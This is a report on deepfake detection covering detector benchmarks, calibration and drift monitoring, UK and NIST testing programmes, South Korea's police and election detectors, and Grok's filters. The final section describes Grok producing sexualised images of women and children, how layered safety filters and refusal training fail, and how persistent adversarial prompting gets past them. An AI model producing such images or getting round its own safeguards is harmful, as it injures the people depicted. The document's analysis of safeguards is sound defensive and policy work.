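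*Deepfake-Eval-2024* tested commercial detectors as they were in December 2024. Both the detectors and the deepfake generators have changed since, so the results are now mainly a historical record.

### Six free tools and an experienced investigator

In the more recent test, by Rettinger and colleagues, two investigators with law enforcement experience used six free tools on 250 images. Three of the tools (Forensically, FotoForensics and InVID & WeVerify) are forensic tools that give no verdict. A typical method is error level analysis, which saves a JPEG again and maps how much each area changes. A pasted-in area may stand out because it has a different compression history, but the investigator has to interpret the map.

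FaceOnLive, Bitmind and DecopyAI are AI classifiers, which label an image "real" or "fake" and give a confidence score. One investigator also judged the same images by eye, using only zoom, before seeing any of the classifiers' results.

| Tool | Type | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | Forensic | 83% | 30% |
| FotoForensics | Forensic | 84% | 43% |
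| InVID & WeVerify | Forensic | 87% | 62% |
| FaceOnLive | AI classifier | 70% | 8% |
| Bitmind | AI classifier | 52% | 8% |
| DecopyAI | AI classifier | 48% | 7% |
| Investigator | By eye | 94% | 7% |

The forensic tools caught more fakes than the AI classifiers but raised many more false alarms. Ordinary resizing or re-saving can look like tampering, and in one picture the tool Forensically flagged repeated architectural details as copied. The AI classifiers seldom flagged a genuine image but missed between 30% and 52% of the fakes. None of the three classifiers detected any of the ten images from HeyGen, a commercial avatar service. Because there were only ten images, a classifier's true detection rate for HeyGen could still be as high as about 26%.

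The comparison between the two types of tool is rough, because the forensic tools judged a different set of 100 images, some of them conventionally edited rather than AI-made. The investigator and the classifiers judged the same 150 images. The investigator was 94% accurate, compared with 79% for FaceOnLive, the best of the six tools. The investigator also did far better than the ordinary viewers described at the start of the report, whose results were near chance. But this was only one trained person, and many of the fakes came from older generators, whose mistakes in eyes and teeth are probably easier to see.

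When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time. The investigator and FaceOnLive disagreed on about 35 images, and the investigator was right on about 29 of them. FaceOnLive could therefore have corrected about six of the investigator's nine mistakes, but only if someone had known in which disagreements it was right.

Sixty per cent of these 150 images were fake. If only 1% had been fake, about 8% of FaceOnLive's flags and 12% of the investigator's would have been correct.

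### When confidence scores mislead

Users might hope that a detector will at least be less confident when it meets something unfamiliar. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, tested whether scores remain trustworthy across generators. The measure was calibration error. It sorts files into groups by score and compares each group's average score with the share of files in it that really are fake:

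calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all files) × |average score − share really fake|

If a detector gives 100 files a score of 0.9 and only 60 are fake, the gap for that group is 0.3.

For three detectors, the correlation between AUC on a generator and calibration error ranged from −0.95 to −0.98, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Each detector's scores were therefore most misleading on the generators it handled worst. A generator's age made no significant difference once Biswas controlled for AUC.

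Recalibration, which converts a detector's scores into more accurate probabilities, solved the problem when Biswas had labelled examples from the generator that made the fakes. It failed without them, and an institution usually has none when it first encounters a new generator. All three detectors were trained on face swaps, so a commercial product with broader training may stay reliable for longer.

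Another approach is to watch for unfamiliar files. In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) added a monitor to four speech detectors. Before it scores a recording, each detector converts it into a list of 1,024 numbers. The monitor compares that list with those for the genuine recordings in the training data, and separately with those for the fakes:

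distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here *z* is the new recording's list, *μ* is the average list for the comparison group, and *Σ* describes how much the lists in that group vary. The monitor sends a recording for review if it is far from both groups, and therefore unfamiliar, or close to both, and therefore ambiguous.

Without the monitor, the detectors' error rates rose from 0.1% to 4.4% on new recordings from the collection they had trained on, to 7% to 18% on other collections, measured at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common. At its normal threshold, one detector accepted 62% of the deepfakes in a collection of more realistic recordings. With the monitor, under 1% got through without review.

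However, the monitor sent about 80% of all the recordings in that collection for review. It sent a similar share of new recordings from the detector's own training collection, partly because genuine voices also look unfamiliar after a change of codec or recording conditions. A newsroom that checks ten clips a day could review that many, but a platform with millions of uploads couldn't. A platform would find a rising alert rate more useful as a sign that the detector needs retesting.

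### The Home Office's tests

The Home Office has run two challenges for makers of detectors. In the first, in 2024, teams had eight weeks and about two million real and synthetic files to work with. They made 17 submissions, and the organisers chose four teams' work for benchmark testing and user trials, according to the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*. One lesson was that more realistic files would have helped. For a later project, the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), a Home Office unit, created a reusable test set for detectors, including those that look for child sexual abuse material. Police told ACE that one seized phone can hold up to a million child abuse images.

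Microsoft hosted the second challenge over four days in January 2026. Teams had to identify real, fake and partly altered media in scenarios about victim identification, election security, organised crime, impersonation and fraudulent documents. Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework challenge aim to meet crisis* quotes ACE as saying that 16 teams took part and that new files arrived at different times to test how teams adapted.

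CREST, a British security research centre, says the challenge combines benchmark testing with a live event, so scores probably exist, but the Home Office does not appear to have published them. Its accounts of the January event include no tool names or results. Even a summary by type of fake, with no company names, would help a police force see what current detectors miss.

In February 2026 the UK government announced a "deepfake detection evaluation framework", a common method for testing detectors against threats such as sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation. The partners include the tax authority HMRC and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. The results will set new standards for industry "once complete", according to the UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*.

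Neither the challenges nor the framework binds buyers. The government promises "clear expectations" for industry, but it has announced no rule requiring a school, police force or platform to choose a tool that did well or drop one that did badly. The Biggish's *UK deepfake detection framework faces skepticism* quotes a critic, Kolochenko, who wants changes to the law instead of unenforceable codes of conduct. He may underrate what standards can do without new legislation. A public body could require a minimum score in its next contract if it had access to the scores.

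### Microsoft as host, researcher and supplier

Microsoft hosted the 2026 challenge, gave practical support to the 2024 one alongside Amazon Web Services, and is working with the government on the framework. It also builds its own detectors. It co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file is a partial alternative to detection. Four of its employees helped create the MNW benchmark, a public collection of test files named after Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights organisation WITNESS.

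A company with all these roles could influence which fakes count as a fair test, or learn about the test files before its competitors. There is no evidence that Microsoft did either. But the government's announcements don't make clear whether Microsoft entered a detector in the challenge, or who could see the files beforehand.

The practical case for involving Microsoft is that few organisations can provide secure computing for an event of this size, and fewer also have researchers who study how people evade detectors. Young and colleagues report that, in one of Microsoft's experiments, training a detector on images designed to fool it cut the success rate of such attacks from 41% to 2%.

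Microsoft's researchers have also been frank about the technology's limits. Young and colleagues speculate that proprietary detectors may be about 95% accurate, but only on known generators and when nobody is trying to evade detection. A company interested only in selling detectors would probably leave out those conditions.

The government could keep Microsoft's help and reduce the conflict of interest by having another partner, such as the Turing Institute, choose the files and calculate the scores. It could also publish a list of everyone who had access to the files before the event.

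### Public and secret test files

Roca and colleagues designed the MNW benchmark to cover many generators, because they believe that a few samples from each reveal more than millions from a handful of generators. The 2025 version has 250 images from each of 43 listed image generators, ten clips from each of 13 video generators, and 40,000 audio clips made with 40 speech generators. Three-quarters of the audio clips are copies with added noise or altered timing. The benchmark also includes real cases that journalists and human rights defenders sent to WITNESS, some of which experts couldn't settle. Microsoft lists the benchmark's latest update as spring 2026.

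A test that covers many video generators with only a few clips from each gives an imprecise result for any one of them. If a detector catches eight of ten clips, its true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If it catches 80% of 250 images, the margin of error is only about five percentage points. Testers also need plenty of genuine files to measure false positives, because the generated files are all fake.

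The terms forbid training a detector on the MNW files, but Roca and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prevent it. They therefore advise buyers not to use the benchmark to evaluate commercial tools, which is the use that would matter most to a school or police force.

Training a detector on a benchmark can greatly raise its score. An audio detector called AASIST had an AUC of 0.43 on the whole of Chandra and colleagues' collection. After they trained it on 60% of the collection, its AUC on the remaining 40% was 0.91. That may have been a real improvement, because the test used different files. A vendor that trained on the test files could get an even higher score from a detector that had only memorised them.

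A secret test set avoids this, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs the test, because they can't judge whether the files resemble the ones they receive or find mistakes in the labels. In a check of *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, the team leader disagreed with 7% to 9% of the labels, mostly over whether a file was too uncertain to include.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and a sample of the files, keep the rest secret during the test, and release those once new files replace them. Outsiders could then check the old results, and vendors would gain little by training on files no longer used in the test. The new files ACE prepared for January 2026 would suit this arrangement, except any too sensitive to release.

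### Teaching forensic examiners to test their own tools

NIST is developing a programme to teach forensic examiners how to validate detectors themselves. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes a training kit with sample media, scoring software and a written method. Examiners will use the kit to learn how to build test sets for their own agencies. NIST wants those sets to include "dirty" evidence, such as low-quality surveillance footage and video that social media has compressed.

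NIST's planned guidelines also call for retesting after every software update and periodic tests against new kinds of fake. After an update, an examiner should run the same files through the old and new versions and compare the results file by file. If each version catches 900 of 1,000 known fakes, the sensitivity hasn't changed, but the new version might miss 60 fakes that the old one caught and catch 60 that the old one missed. An examiner who compared only the totals wouldn't know that the detector had become less reliable on some types of evidence. The comparison requires access to both versions, which a cloud service may not offer.

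A periodic test needs new files each time. A detector that no one has updated will give the same answers to last year's fakes, so repeating the old test would not show whether it misses this year's.

NIST recommends measuring a detector's performance with the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under that curve (AUC). A court should also hear how often the tool flags genuine files as fake at the threshold the examiner used.

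Examiners who test their own tools will understand the limits better when they testify, and a vendor can't train on files it has never seen. But an agency that has already paid for a detector has a reason to judge it leniently, and results from different agencies' test sets won't be comparable. It would help if agencies published their results and shared some of their test files with each other.

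The programme is at an early stage. As of August 2026, NIST had not yet published a planned request for information about the tools that examiners use. The US government's AI plan recommends that NIST consider turning the programme into a guideline and a voluntary benchmark, which agencies would be free to ignore.

NIST's GenAI project is building a separate benchmark from highly realistic faces of people who don't exist. It swaps their faces and bodies, changes their surroundings and alters some pictures to evade detectors. Using synthetic people protects real people's privacy, but a test made up entirely of them couldn't measure how often a detector flags a genuine photograph as fake.

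### The harm done by a trusted detector

Young and colleagues warn that a good test result can create a risk, because the deepfakes that the most trusted detectors miss do the most damage.

A stronger detector could reduce or increase the total damage. Suppose a weak detector misses 30 of 100 fakes and staff believe half of its all-clears, so they accept 15 fakes. A strong detector misses five, but staff believe all its all-clears and accept all five. The strong detector leads to more total damage only if each accepted fake does more than three times as much damage as before. That could happen if a newsroom stopped checking sources once it had bought a good detector. An institution can prevent much of this damage by continuing its other checks in the most serious cases, whatever the detector's score.

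Young and colleagues also describe an attack that works even if the detector makes no mistakes. The attacker feeds a genuine photo into a generator to make a similar synthetic picture. The detector correctly labels the synthetic picture as AI-made, and the attacker uses that result to cast doubt on the original. Measuring the detector's error rates would not expose this problem. Young and colleagues argue that the only reliable defence is a digital signature on the original file.

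### Whether researchers prepared for the wrong deepfakes

A detector can also do well in a test but be of little use against the deepfakes that do the most harm. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, May 2026) argues that researchers had spent years preparing for fake videos of politicians, while most of the harm came from fraud, cloned voices and sexual images made by victims' peers.

Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a particular threat, 71% concerned videos of public figures and 28.5% concerned audio, nearly all of it prerecorded. Only one paper dealt with sexual images made by peers, and none dealt with live deception such as a fake video call. None of 13 widely cited benchmarks covered either problem.

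The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding a major election in 2024. When fake political videos appeared, journalists and ordinary users, rather than detectors, usually exposed them.

Raza gives three reasons why research hasn't caught up. Reviewers can compare papers more easily when the papers use familiar benchmarks. Researchers can share videos of politicians but not sexual images of real people. And a deepfake of a president attracts more press coverage and funding than a fake image of a pupil.

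Raza's counts rely on keyword rules to sort the papers, and Raza acknowledges that these rules pick up little from conferences on computer security and human–computer interaction, where studies of abuse often appear. A detector trained on politicians' faces might also work on a classmate's, but Raza found almost no evidence that researchers had tested this. No fake proved decisive in 2024, but a future one could, and Rangarajan thinks a video like the Irish one could move a significant number of British votes.

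For sexual images, better detection would solve only part of the problem. A victim needs the picture taken down whether or not AI made it, and a detector can't establish who made it or whether the person shown consented. Raza's proposals partly address this by combining detection on people's own devices with support for victims.

The Home Office's framework covers several of the threats that Raza considers neglected, including fraud and non-consensual sexual images. Some of the necessary test files could never be public. University researchers can't lawfully build an open collection of child abuse material, but police already hold such material as evidence. A secret test run by the state may be the only realistic option for this kind of abuse, and the Home Office could safely publish only the scores.

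## South Korea's deepfake detector for police and elections

While the British Home Office tests deepfake detectors that other organisations make, South Korea's government has helped to build its own. Police announced the first in 2024, and the election authority adopted another in 2025. In June 2026 the interior ministry agreed to share a detector with two agencies that deal with sexual deepfakes.

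### A police tool for finding leads

In March 2024, shortly before a general election, South Korean police announced software that takes five to ten minutes to judge whether a video is genuine. They put its success rate at 80%, according to The Korea Times' *Police develop deepfake detection tool to stamp out AI-driven crimes*. They said they would use the results to guide investigations, not as direct evidence, and would also consult AI experts from universities and companies in election cases.

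These limits suited the tool. The 80% could be its accuracy or its sensitivity, but either way the tool would make too many mistakes to be relied on in court. A detective with 50 suspicious videos can still use it to decide which to examine first, as long as a low score doesn't end the inquiry.

The police's existing detector was trained on Western data. The police said their new one was trained on 5.2 million items featuring about 5,400 Koreans and "related figures". DeepBrain AI (2024), a South Korean company that makes AI avatars, announced in the same month that it had developed a detector with the police. It also reported 5.2 million training items but counted only 1 million of them as Korean.

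The two announcements almost certainly describe the same tool. If so, the police used software that DeepBrain AI also sold to anyone as an online service. A forger who bought access could have tested fakes against it before publishing them.

### The 2025 presidential election

In April 2025 the National Election Commission began using a model called Aegis to look for deepfakes of presidential candidates. The National Forensic Service, the state's crime laboratory, had developed it with the Korea Electronics Technology Institute, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's election watchdog introduces AI solution to detect deepfake videos* (2025). The commission checked videos in three stages:

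1. Staff watched and listened to the video.
2. If they couldn't easily tell whether it was fake, they ran Aegis and cross-checked its result with other models.
3. AI experts made a judgement.

In July the interior ministry published results for an "AI Deepfake Analysis Model" that it said it had completed with the forensic service in April. This may be Aegis under another name, but the two accounts name different developers. Anyone checking the model's record would first have to find out which model produced which result.

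The ministry's model was trained on 690,000 videos and 1.62 million audio items, according to Financial News' *AI to Block Deepfakes... Completion of Detection Model Development* (2025). It estimates the probability that a file is synthetic and how the degree of manipulation changes during a recording. In May and June 2025, the forensic service used it on 60 pieces of evidence in 15 cases. Thirteen cases concerned presidential candidates and two concerned digital sex crimes.

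The ministry called these analyses successful, but a completed analysis can still be wrong. Even if someone had independently confirmed all 60 results, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%.

In one case, someone had put a person's face from social media onto a nude image, and the model found distortions around the edge of the face. Asia Business Daily's *Deepfakes Tracked by AI... Government Develops Analysis Model* calls the result "decisive scientific evidence" for blocking the material and opening an investigation. The police had described their own tool less strongly a year earlier, although opening an investigation requires much less proof than a conviction.

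The ministry also credited the model with helping the commission find and delete more than 10,000 illegal election items. Ahn (2026), in *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election*, puts the number at 10,510 and describes them as items the authorities detected. 최 (2026), in *정부, 지방선거 딥페이크 조작 대응 강화*, describes the same 10,510 as deletion requests. Neither description means that the model itself detected them. Staff looked at each video first and used software only for the difficult ones, so they may have identified most of the 10,510 without it.

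The commission had made only 388 such requests during the 2024 general election. The increase could reflect more deepfakes, closer monitoring or both.

### What 92% accuracy means

In March 2026 the ministry announced that its detector had reached about 92% accuracy and that the commission would use it in the local elections on 3 June. The earlier model had scored 76%, according to Say Hi Korean's *정부, ‘AI 딥페이크 탐지 기술’ 6월 지방선거 도입* (2026), which appears to carry a government news article. The new version analyses the whole video and examines areas such as the face in detail. The ministry had drawn on a December 2025 contest with 268 teams and planned to give the commission the five best models.

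The ministry says the 92% comes from its validation of the model. Neither Ahn nor Say Hi Korean reports which files were used in the test, who ran it, or what the sensitivity and false positive rate were. It is also unclear whether the 92% is the accuracy of one of the five models or of some combination of them. The error rate fell by two-thirds, from 24% to 8%, if the old and new versions were given the same test, but the comparison means little if the tests were different.

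Two very different detectors can both be 92% accurate. The table compares two hypothetical ones, first on a balanced test and then on 10,000 files of which 100 are fake.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 1% |
| **Half the files are fake** | | |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Precision | 87% | 99% |
| **100 of 10,000 files are fake** | | |
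| Fakes flagged | 99 | 85 |
| Genuine files flagged | 1,485 | 99 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 99% |
| Precision | 6% | 46% |

Detector A would suit an investigator who must not miss a fake and has time to check nearly 1,600 flags. Detector B would be much safer for removing posts, though more than half of its flags would still be wrong at that base rate. Someone who knows only that a detector is 92% accurate can't tell which kind it is.

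The commission's errors would also depend on how it combined the five models. Suppose each had Detector B's error rates and their mistakes were independent. If the commission acted whenever any one of the five flagged a video, it would wrongly flag about 485 of the 9,900 genuine files (4.9%). If it waited until all five agreed, it would catch only 44% of the fakes. A majority vote would catch 97% and almost never flag a genuine file. In practice, detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote would help less.

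A single figure for video and audio can also hide a weakness in one of them. In *딥페이크 탐지 AI도 '구조적 한계'...보안 판 새로 짜야* (박, 2026), Han Jong-ki of Sejong University describes detectors whose accuracy on noisy Korean speech fell to between 35% and 53%. Another method, which relied on a speech-recognition model trained only on English, flagged 93% of genuine Korean recordings as fake. Han doesn't attribute these results to the government's model, but they show why South Korea needs detectors trained on Korean speech and why the ministry should publish separate error rates for it.

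### Removing posts before a vote

South Korean law bans deepfake videos made for electioneering during the 90 days before an election. Interior Minister Yun Ho-jung said in April 2026 that AI campaign material is illegal even if it is labeled, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026). The ban therefore also covers videos that don't deceive anyone. Deepfakes from the 2025 campaign included one of the eventual winner, Lee Jae-myung, in prison clothes and one of another politician, Han Dong-hoon, taking off a wig.

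A rule like this gives a detector more influence than a rule against deception would. If a video is plainly campaign material, the main remaining question is whether AI made it, which is what a detector is meant to determine. The forensic service also wanted Aegis to assess whether the maker had malicious intent, according to an official quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily. Intent is much harder to judge, because the same clip can be a joke or a smear depending on which account posts it.

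By 27 May 2026, a week before the local elections, deletion requests had reached 10,319, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. Detection errors are hard to repair that late in a campaign. A missed fake may reach voters before anyone can correct it, and if a false positive removes a genuine recording of something a candidate said, restoring it after the vote does little good.

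The commission's staff and outside experts are the main protection against false positives. They can look for the original footage or ask the candidate's campaign, which a detector can't do. Their review is less useful if they see a high score first and look only for reasons to agree with it. In 2025 the commission had its staff view the material themselves first, which reduces that risk.

The ministry's announcements explain how officials find and remove posts but not how someone can contest a mistaken removal. Election law may provide a way to do so, but a decision would have to come within days. The person would also need to know whether a detector had flagged the post and what result it gave.

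### Faster help for victims of sexual deepfakes

South Korea's media regulator received 17,378 deepfake sex-crime videos for review between January and August 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). It received 15,808 in all of 2025 and 23,109 in 2024.

On 25 June 2026 the interior ministry agreed to share its detector with the gender equality ministry and the Broadcasting and Media Communications Commission. When one of them receives a suspicious video, the model will make a first assessment, and officials will pass the result to the teams that arrange deletion, blocking and support for victims. The gender equality ministry will also keep using its private detectors, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Use 'AI Deepfake Analysis Model' to Respond to Sexual Crimes* (2026).

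The government's case for speed is strongest for sexual deepfakes, because people can keep copying a video while it stays online. False positives also do less harm than they do in an election. If the person shown in a sexual video has reported it and the detector wrongly flags it as a deepfake, officials should still remove it, because that person never agreed to its publication. A missed fake is more dangerous if a low score moves the victim's report to the back of the queue. Officials should therefore use the detector to speed up deletions, but never to delay them.

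Identifying a deepfake is often easier than getting foreign platforms to remove it or give police data, and a better detector won't help with either. Overseas websites rarely comply with removal requests, an official at the regulator said in The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*. When they don't, the regulator asks internet providers to block access within South Korea, but the video stays online elsewhere. Police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign platforms and messaging services and received answers to about 58%.

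The agencies must also protect the videos they examine, since a leak would repeat the original harm. They have promised to restrict unnecessary copying, sharing and storage, and the gender equality ministry will set standards for handling the files. Asia Business Daily's account of the agreement gives no time limit for keeping the videos.

### Proving that a recording is fake

Forensic laboratories sometimes can't tell whether AI produced a recording, as happened in a criminal case involving the actor Kim Soo-hyun. In 2025 a YouTuber made damaging allegations about Kim's relationship with another actor, Kim Sae-ron, who had died. The evidence included an audio recording that supposedly contained her voice. When police later asked the forensic service whether the recording was AI-generated, the service replied that it couldn't tell because the police hadn't supplied the original file, according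 to The Korea Times' *AI-fabricated witch hunt against Kim Soo-hyun may be 1st of many* (2026).

Police still concluded that the recording was fake, based on how it had spread, witness statements and signs that someone had altered text messages in the same case. Several conflicting versions of the recording also existed. Kim's lawyer said the source had given people completely different recordings of what was supposedly the same conversation.

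The government had said its model could analyse evidence degraded by repeated uploads and downloads. The forensic service's answer may not contradict this, because it's unclear whether the laboratory ran the model on the recording. Declining to judge a poor copy was also more responsible than reporting a score that nobody could defend. But investigators often have only a copy, so a model that needs the original will have limited use in court.

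Watermarks can also mislead detectors. 박 describes research on speech detectors trained on data in which only the synthetic voices carried a watermark, a hidden signal that marks a recording as AI-made. The detectors learned to detect the watermark instead of signs of synthesis, so they missed synthetic voices without a watermark and flagged human voices that had one. In a controlled experiment, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common rose from 16% to 75%. Someone could exploit this weakness to discredit a genuine recording by adding a watermark to it.

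Even a correct result doesn't identify who made the deepfake. To link it to a suspect, police need evidence such as the original file, account and login records, or traces of the software used. They have placed 52 AI analysts in regional forces and are developing ways to recover a suspect's prompts and history from generative AI services. They are also spending 9.1 billion won between 2025 and 2027 on a new detector that will, among other things, compare a speaker's lip movements with the voice.

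A conviction requires far more certainty than a search for leads. If half of the files that reach the laboratory are fake, about one in eight of Detector A's flags would be wrong, and about one in 86 of Detector B's. Both figures are averages, and the risk may be much higher for a noisy recording. The ministry's 2025 results list analyses and deletions but no court ruling on the model's reliability. Lee Chang-hyun, a law professor and former prosecutor, says in The Korea Times' article on the Kim Soo-hyun case that it may be unclear how prosecutors should prove that AI fabricated a piece of evidence, though he expects better analysis to help.

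### How other police forces use detectors

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, has studied how forces in Southeast Asia deal with AI-generated media. Some can't afford to buy or build a detector, so they use open-source tools, which INTERPOL calls inaccurate and inefficient. Malaysia's police bought an audio detector that can run on their own premises, so sensitive recordings don't have to leave their servers. A Philippine cybercrime agency bought one that can identify a deepfake video in 30 seconds. INTERPOL describes what these tools can do but gives no error rates for them.

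Singapore's police use several detectors, some bought and some made by the state, including one called AlchemiX. For deeper analysis, they also examine metadata, the file's structure and traces left by the camera's sensor. These checks can reveal problems that a detector misses, and an expert can explain them to a court more easily than a detector's score.

One of Singapore's audio tools lets analysts choose the detection model and set the thresholds for a red, amber or green result. Analysts can adjust the tool to the task, but the same recording could be rated amber in one office and red in another. A court would need to know the settings and whether the analyst chose them before or after seeing the score.

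INTERPOL reports that uncertainty about whether courts will accept AI-based findings is holding back investigations. It wants clear procedures for documenting, validating and presenting these findings. *False Facades*, its guide for police, describes current detectors as often inaccurate, inconsistent and opaque. The guide advises investigators to put more effort into proving that genuine files are genuine, by recording where each file came from and who has handled it. Such records would help with footage that police collect themselves, but not with an anonymous clip that has already passed through many accounts.

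### The state as developer and user

A government detector has advantages. The state can train it on Korean faces and voices, which a foreign company might neglect, and keep victims' videos on its own systems. It also doesn't depend on a vendor that could raise the price or withdraw the product. The state worked with others on the Aegis project, including the university KAIST and Cleon, a company that generates AI faces and voices.

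The same government builds the detector, reports its accuracy and uses the results. The interior ministry developed the model with the forensic service, which is part of the ministry, and coordinates the official response to false election content. Ministers also usually belong to a party with candidates in the election. If the detector wrongly flagged a video that embarrassed the government, officials would have no independent test to show that the mistake was innocent. These ties don't show that anyone has misused the detector.

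The election commission is a somewhat independent check on Aegis, because it has its own staff and experts and has compared Aegis with other models. The gender equality ministry's private detectors could serve as a similar check. These checks will weaken if agencies come to rely on Aegis alone. A second agency that runs the same model on the same file will get the same answer, which may look like confirmation but adds no new evidence.

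Sharing the model will also make it harder to abandon. The forensic service plans to build it into its system for authenticating digital evidence, and other agencies will design their procedures around it. If they later replace it, they will have to retrain staff and may have to explain what the change means for old cases, though they won't owe a vendor a cancellation fee.

The government could get an independent test without giving up control of the detector. It could ask a university with no part in the project to collect new files, including genuine campaign videos and Korean phone recordings, and run all five contest models on them. The university could publish each model's sensitivity and false positive rate, separately for video and speech, while keeping the files secret from forgers.

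## Grok's filters against sexual images of real people

South Korea's government tests the detector it helped to build. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has an even closer interest in its own test results, because its filters have to block sexual images that its own generator would otherwise produce. Grok has an account on Musk's social network, X, and around the end of 2025 people could post a photo there and ask Grok to alter it.

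Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok needed only a picture and a few words to generate images that undressed children, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes showed them suffering physical harm. Users also targeted women, and the images spread on the platform where they were made.

### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised pictures of women and children within days, according to LexisNexis (2026). If that took ten days, Grok averaged three to four such images a second. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each could check about 2,900 in an eight-hour shift, so checking these images alone would have taken more than 100 people. Grok's safety team, Vergnolle writes, reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025,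 so almost all of the protection had to come from software.

Vergnolle also writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, and links to CCDH's research. Since the three million is an estimate, the 23,000 probably is too, and "at least" makes it sound like a count. Researchers usually get such figures by classifying a random sample and scaling up. If they found 50 images of children among 10,000 sampled from four million, they would estimate 20,000 in total, but the true number could be from about 15,000 to 26,000. Mistakes about age may matter more. If the researchers mistook one adult in 500 for a child, they would add about 20 false cases to the 50.

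A study by the research group AI Forensics drew on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Such posts show what people asked for in public, including requests that Grok may have refused, but not what people made in the separate Grok app, where only the user sees the result. Neither approach could measure the filters' sensitivity, which would require knowing how many prohibited requests Grok blocked.

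### Four places to stop an image

A generative service can intervene at several points.

Before the generator starts, a classifier scores the user's words, and the service refuses the request if the score is above a threshold. The service can also check an uploaded photo for nudity or a young-looking face. Because these checks run before the picture exists, an innocent request may still lead to a sexual image.

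Developers can train a model to refuse prohibited requests by giving it many examples of such requests paired with refusals and adjusting it until it is likely to refuse. This training makes refusals more likely but doesn't add a fixed rule, so the model refuses less reliably when a request is unlike its training examples. If a chatbot passes instructions to a separate image generator, teaching the chatbot to refuse doesn't limit what the generator can draw.

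Another classifier scores the finished image before the user sees it. This is the best stage to catch a request that looked harmless but produced a sexual image. But the classifier can't identify the person shown or determine whether that person exists.

The service can restrict accounts by limiting image tools to paying or adult users, capping requests, blocking some countries and banning offenders. These restrictions depend only on facts about the user, regardless of who the image shows.

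The stages catch more together than any one does alone. If three checks each miss 10% of prohibited requests, and their misses are independent, one request in 1,000 gets past all of them. That would still have let through 3,000 images out of three million attempts. In practice more would get through, because developers tend to train the checks on similar examples, so the checks miss some of the same requests. A user with a one-in-1,000 chance of success per attempt also has nearly a one-in-ten chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, which is a good reason to cap attempts and close the accounts of people who keep trying.

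### Why no filter can see consent

A woman who uploads her own holiday photo and a stranger who copied it from her profile send the same file. The user can claim to have permission, but a classifier can't verify the claim. The finished image also looks the same in both cases.

A sexual image of a child is unlawful regardless of consent, so the filter has to estimate age. No classifier can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old by appearance. A careful service would therefore treat anyone who might be under 18 as a child, and would refuse some requests from young adults.

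The EU has made consent the legal test. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts without consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A court can ask the person shown whether she agreed, but an image generator has no way to check with her, so the company has to find some substitute.

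The EU's agreed ban on nudification apps covered AI systems sold to create such content and those sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). The second category could include a general chatbot like Grok. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards, but neither establishes whether the person shown consented.

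The most dependable substitute is to refuse a whole category of images, whoever asks. The filter then has to determine whether the person in the photo is real and whether the clothing is revealing. Both are difficult, but they replace a question that no filter can answer.

### What X and xAI changed

In early January 2026, X's safety account said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In that statement, X promised to punish users after the fact but announced no change to Grok. *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* (Cress and McMahon, 2026) reports that X was still referring journalists to the statement when the British investigation began.

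The company also limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers, to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool, according to DW. On 14 January it announced technical restrictions. The table shows what X's wording covered.

| Measure | Where it applied | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| No editing of real people into revealing clothing | Grok's account on X, for all users in all countries | The separate Grok app |
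| No generating of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar | Grok's account and Grok within X, only where such images are illegal | Countries where they are legal, and the app |
| Payment required to create or edit images | Grok's account on X | Paying subscribers, and the app |

X also promised to remove posts that showed child sexual abuse or people nude without their consent, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

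The editing rule is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't depend on consent, payment or location. The country-by-country rule is weaker because a picture made in one country can be seen in another almost immediately, though it does spare users from a ban that their own country's law doesn't require. Requiring payment helps X identify who made an image, which may deter some people and would help police, but it won't stop a subscriber who isn't afraid of being identified.

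Musk blamed the failures on "user requests" and on occasions when "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts does something unexpected", according to techyes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses* (2026). He is partly right, because users choose the victims and people who attack filters for long enough find gaps in them. No company could promise that its generator will never produce a prohibited image.

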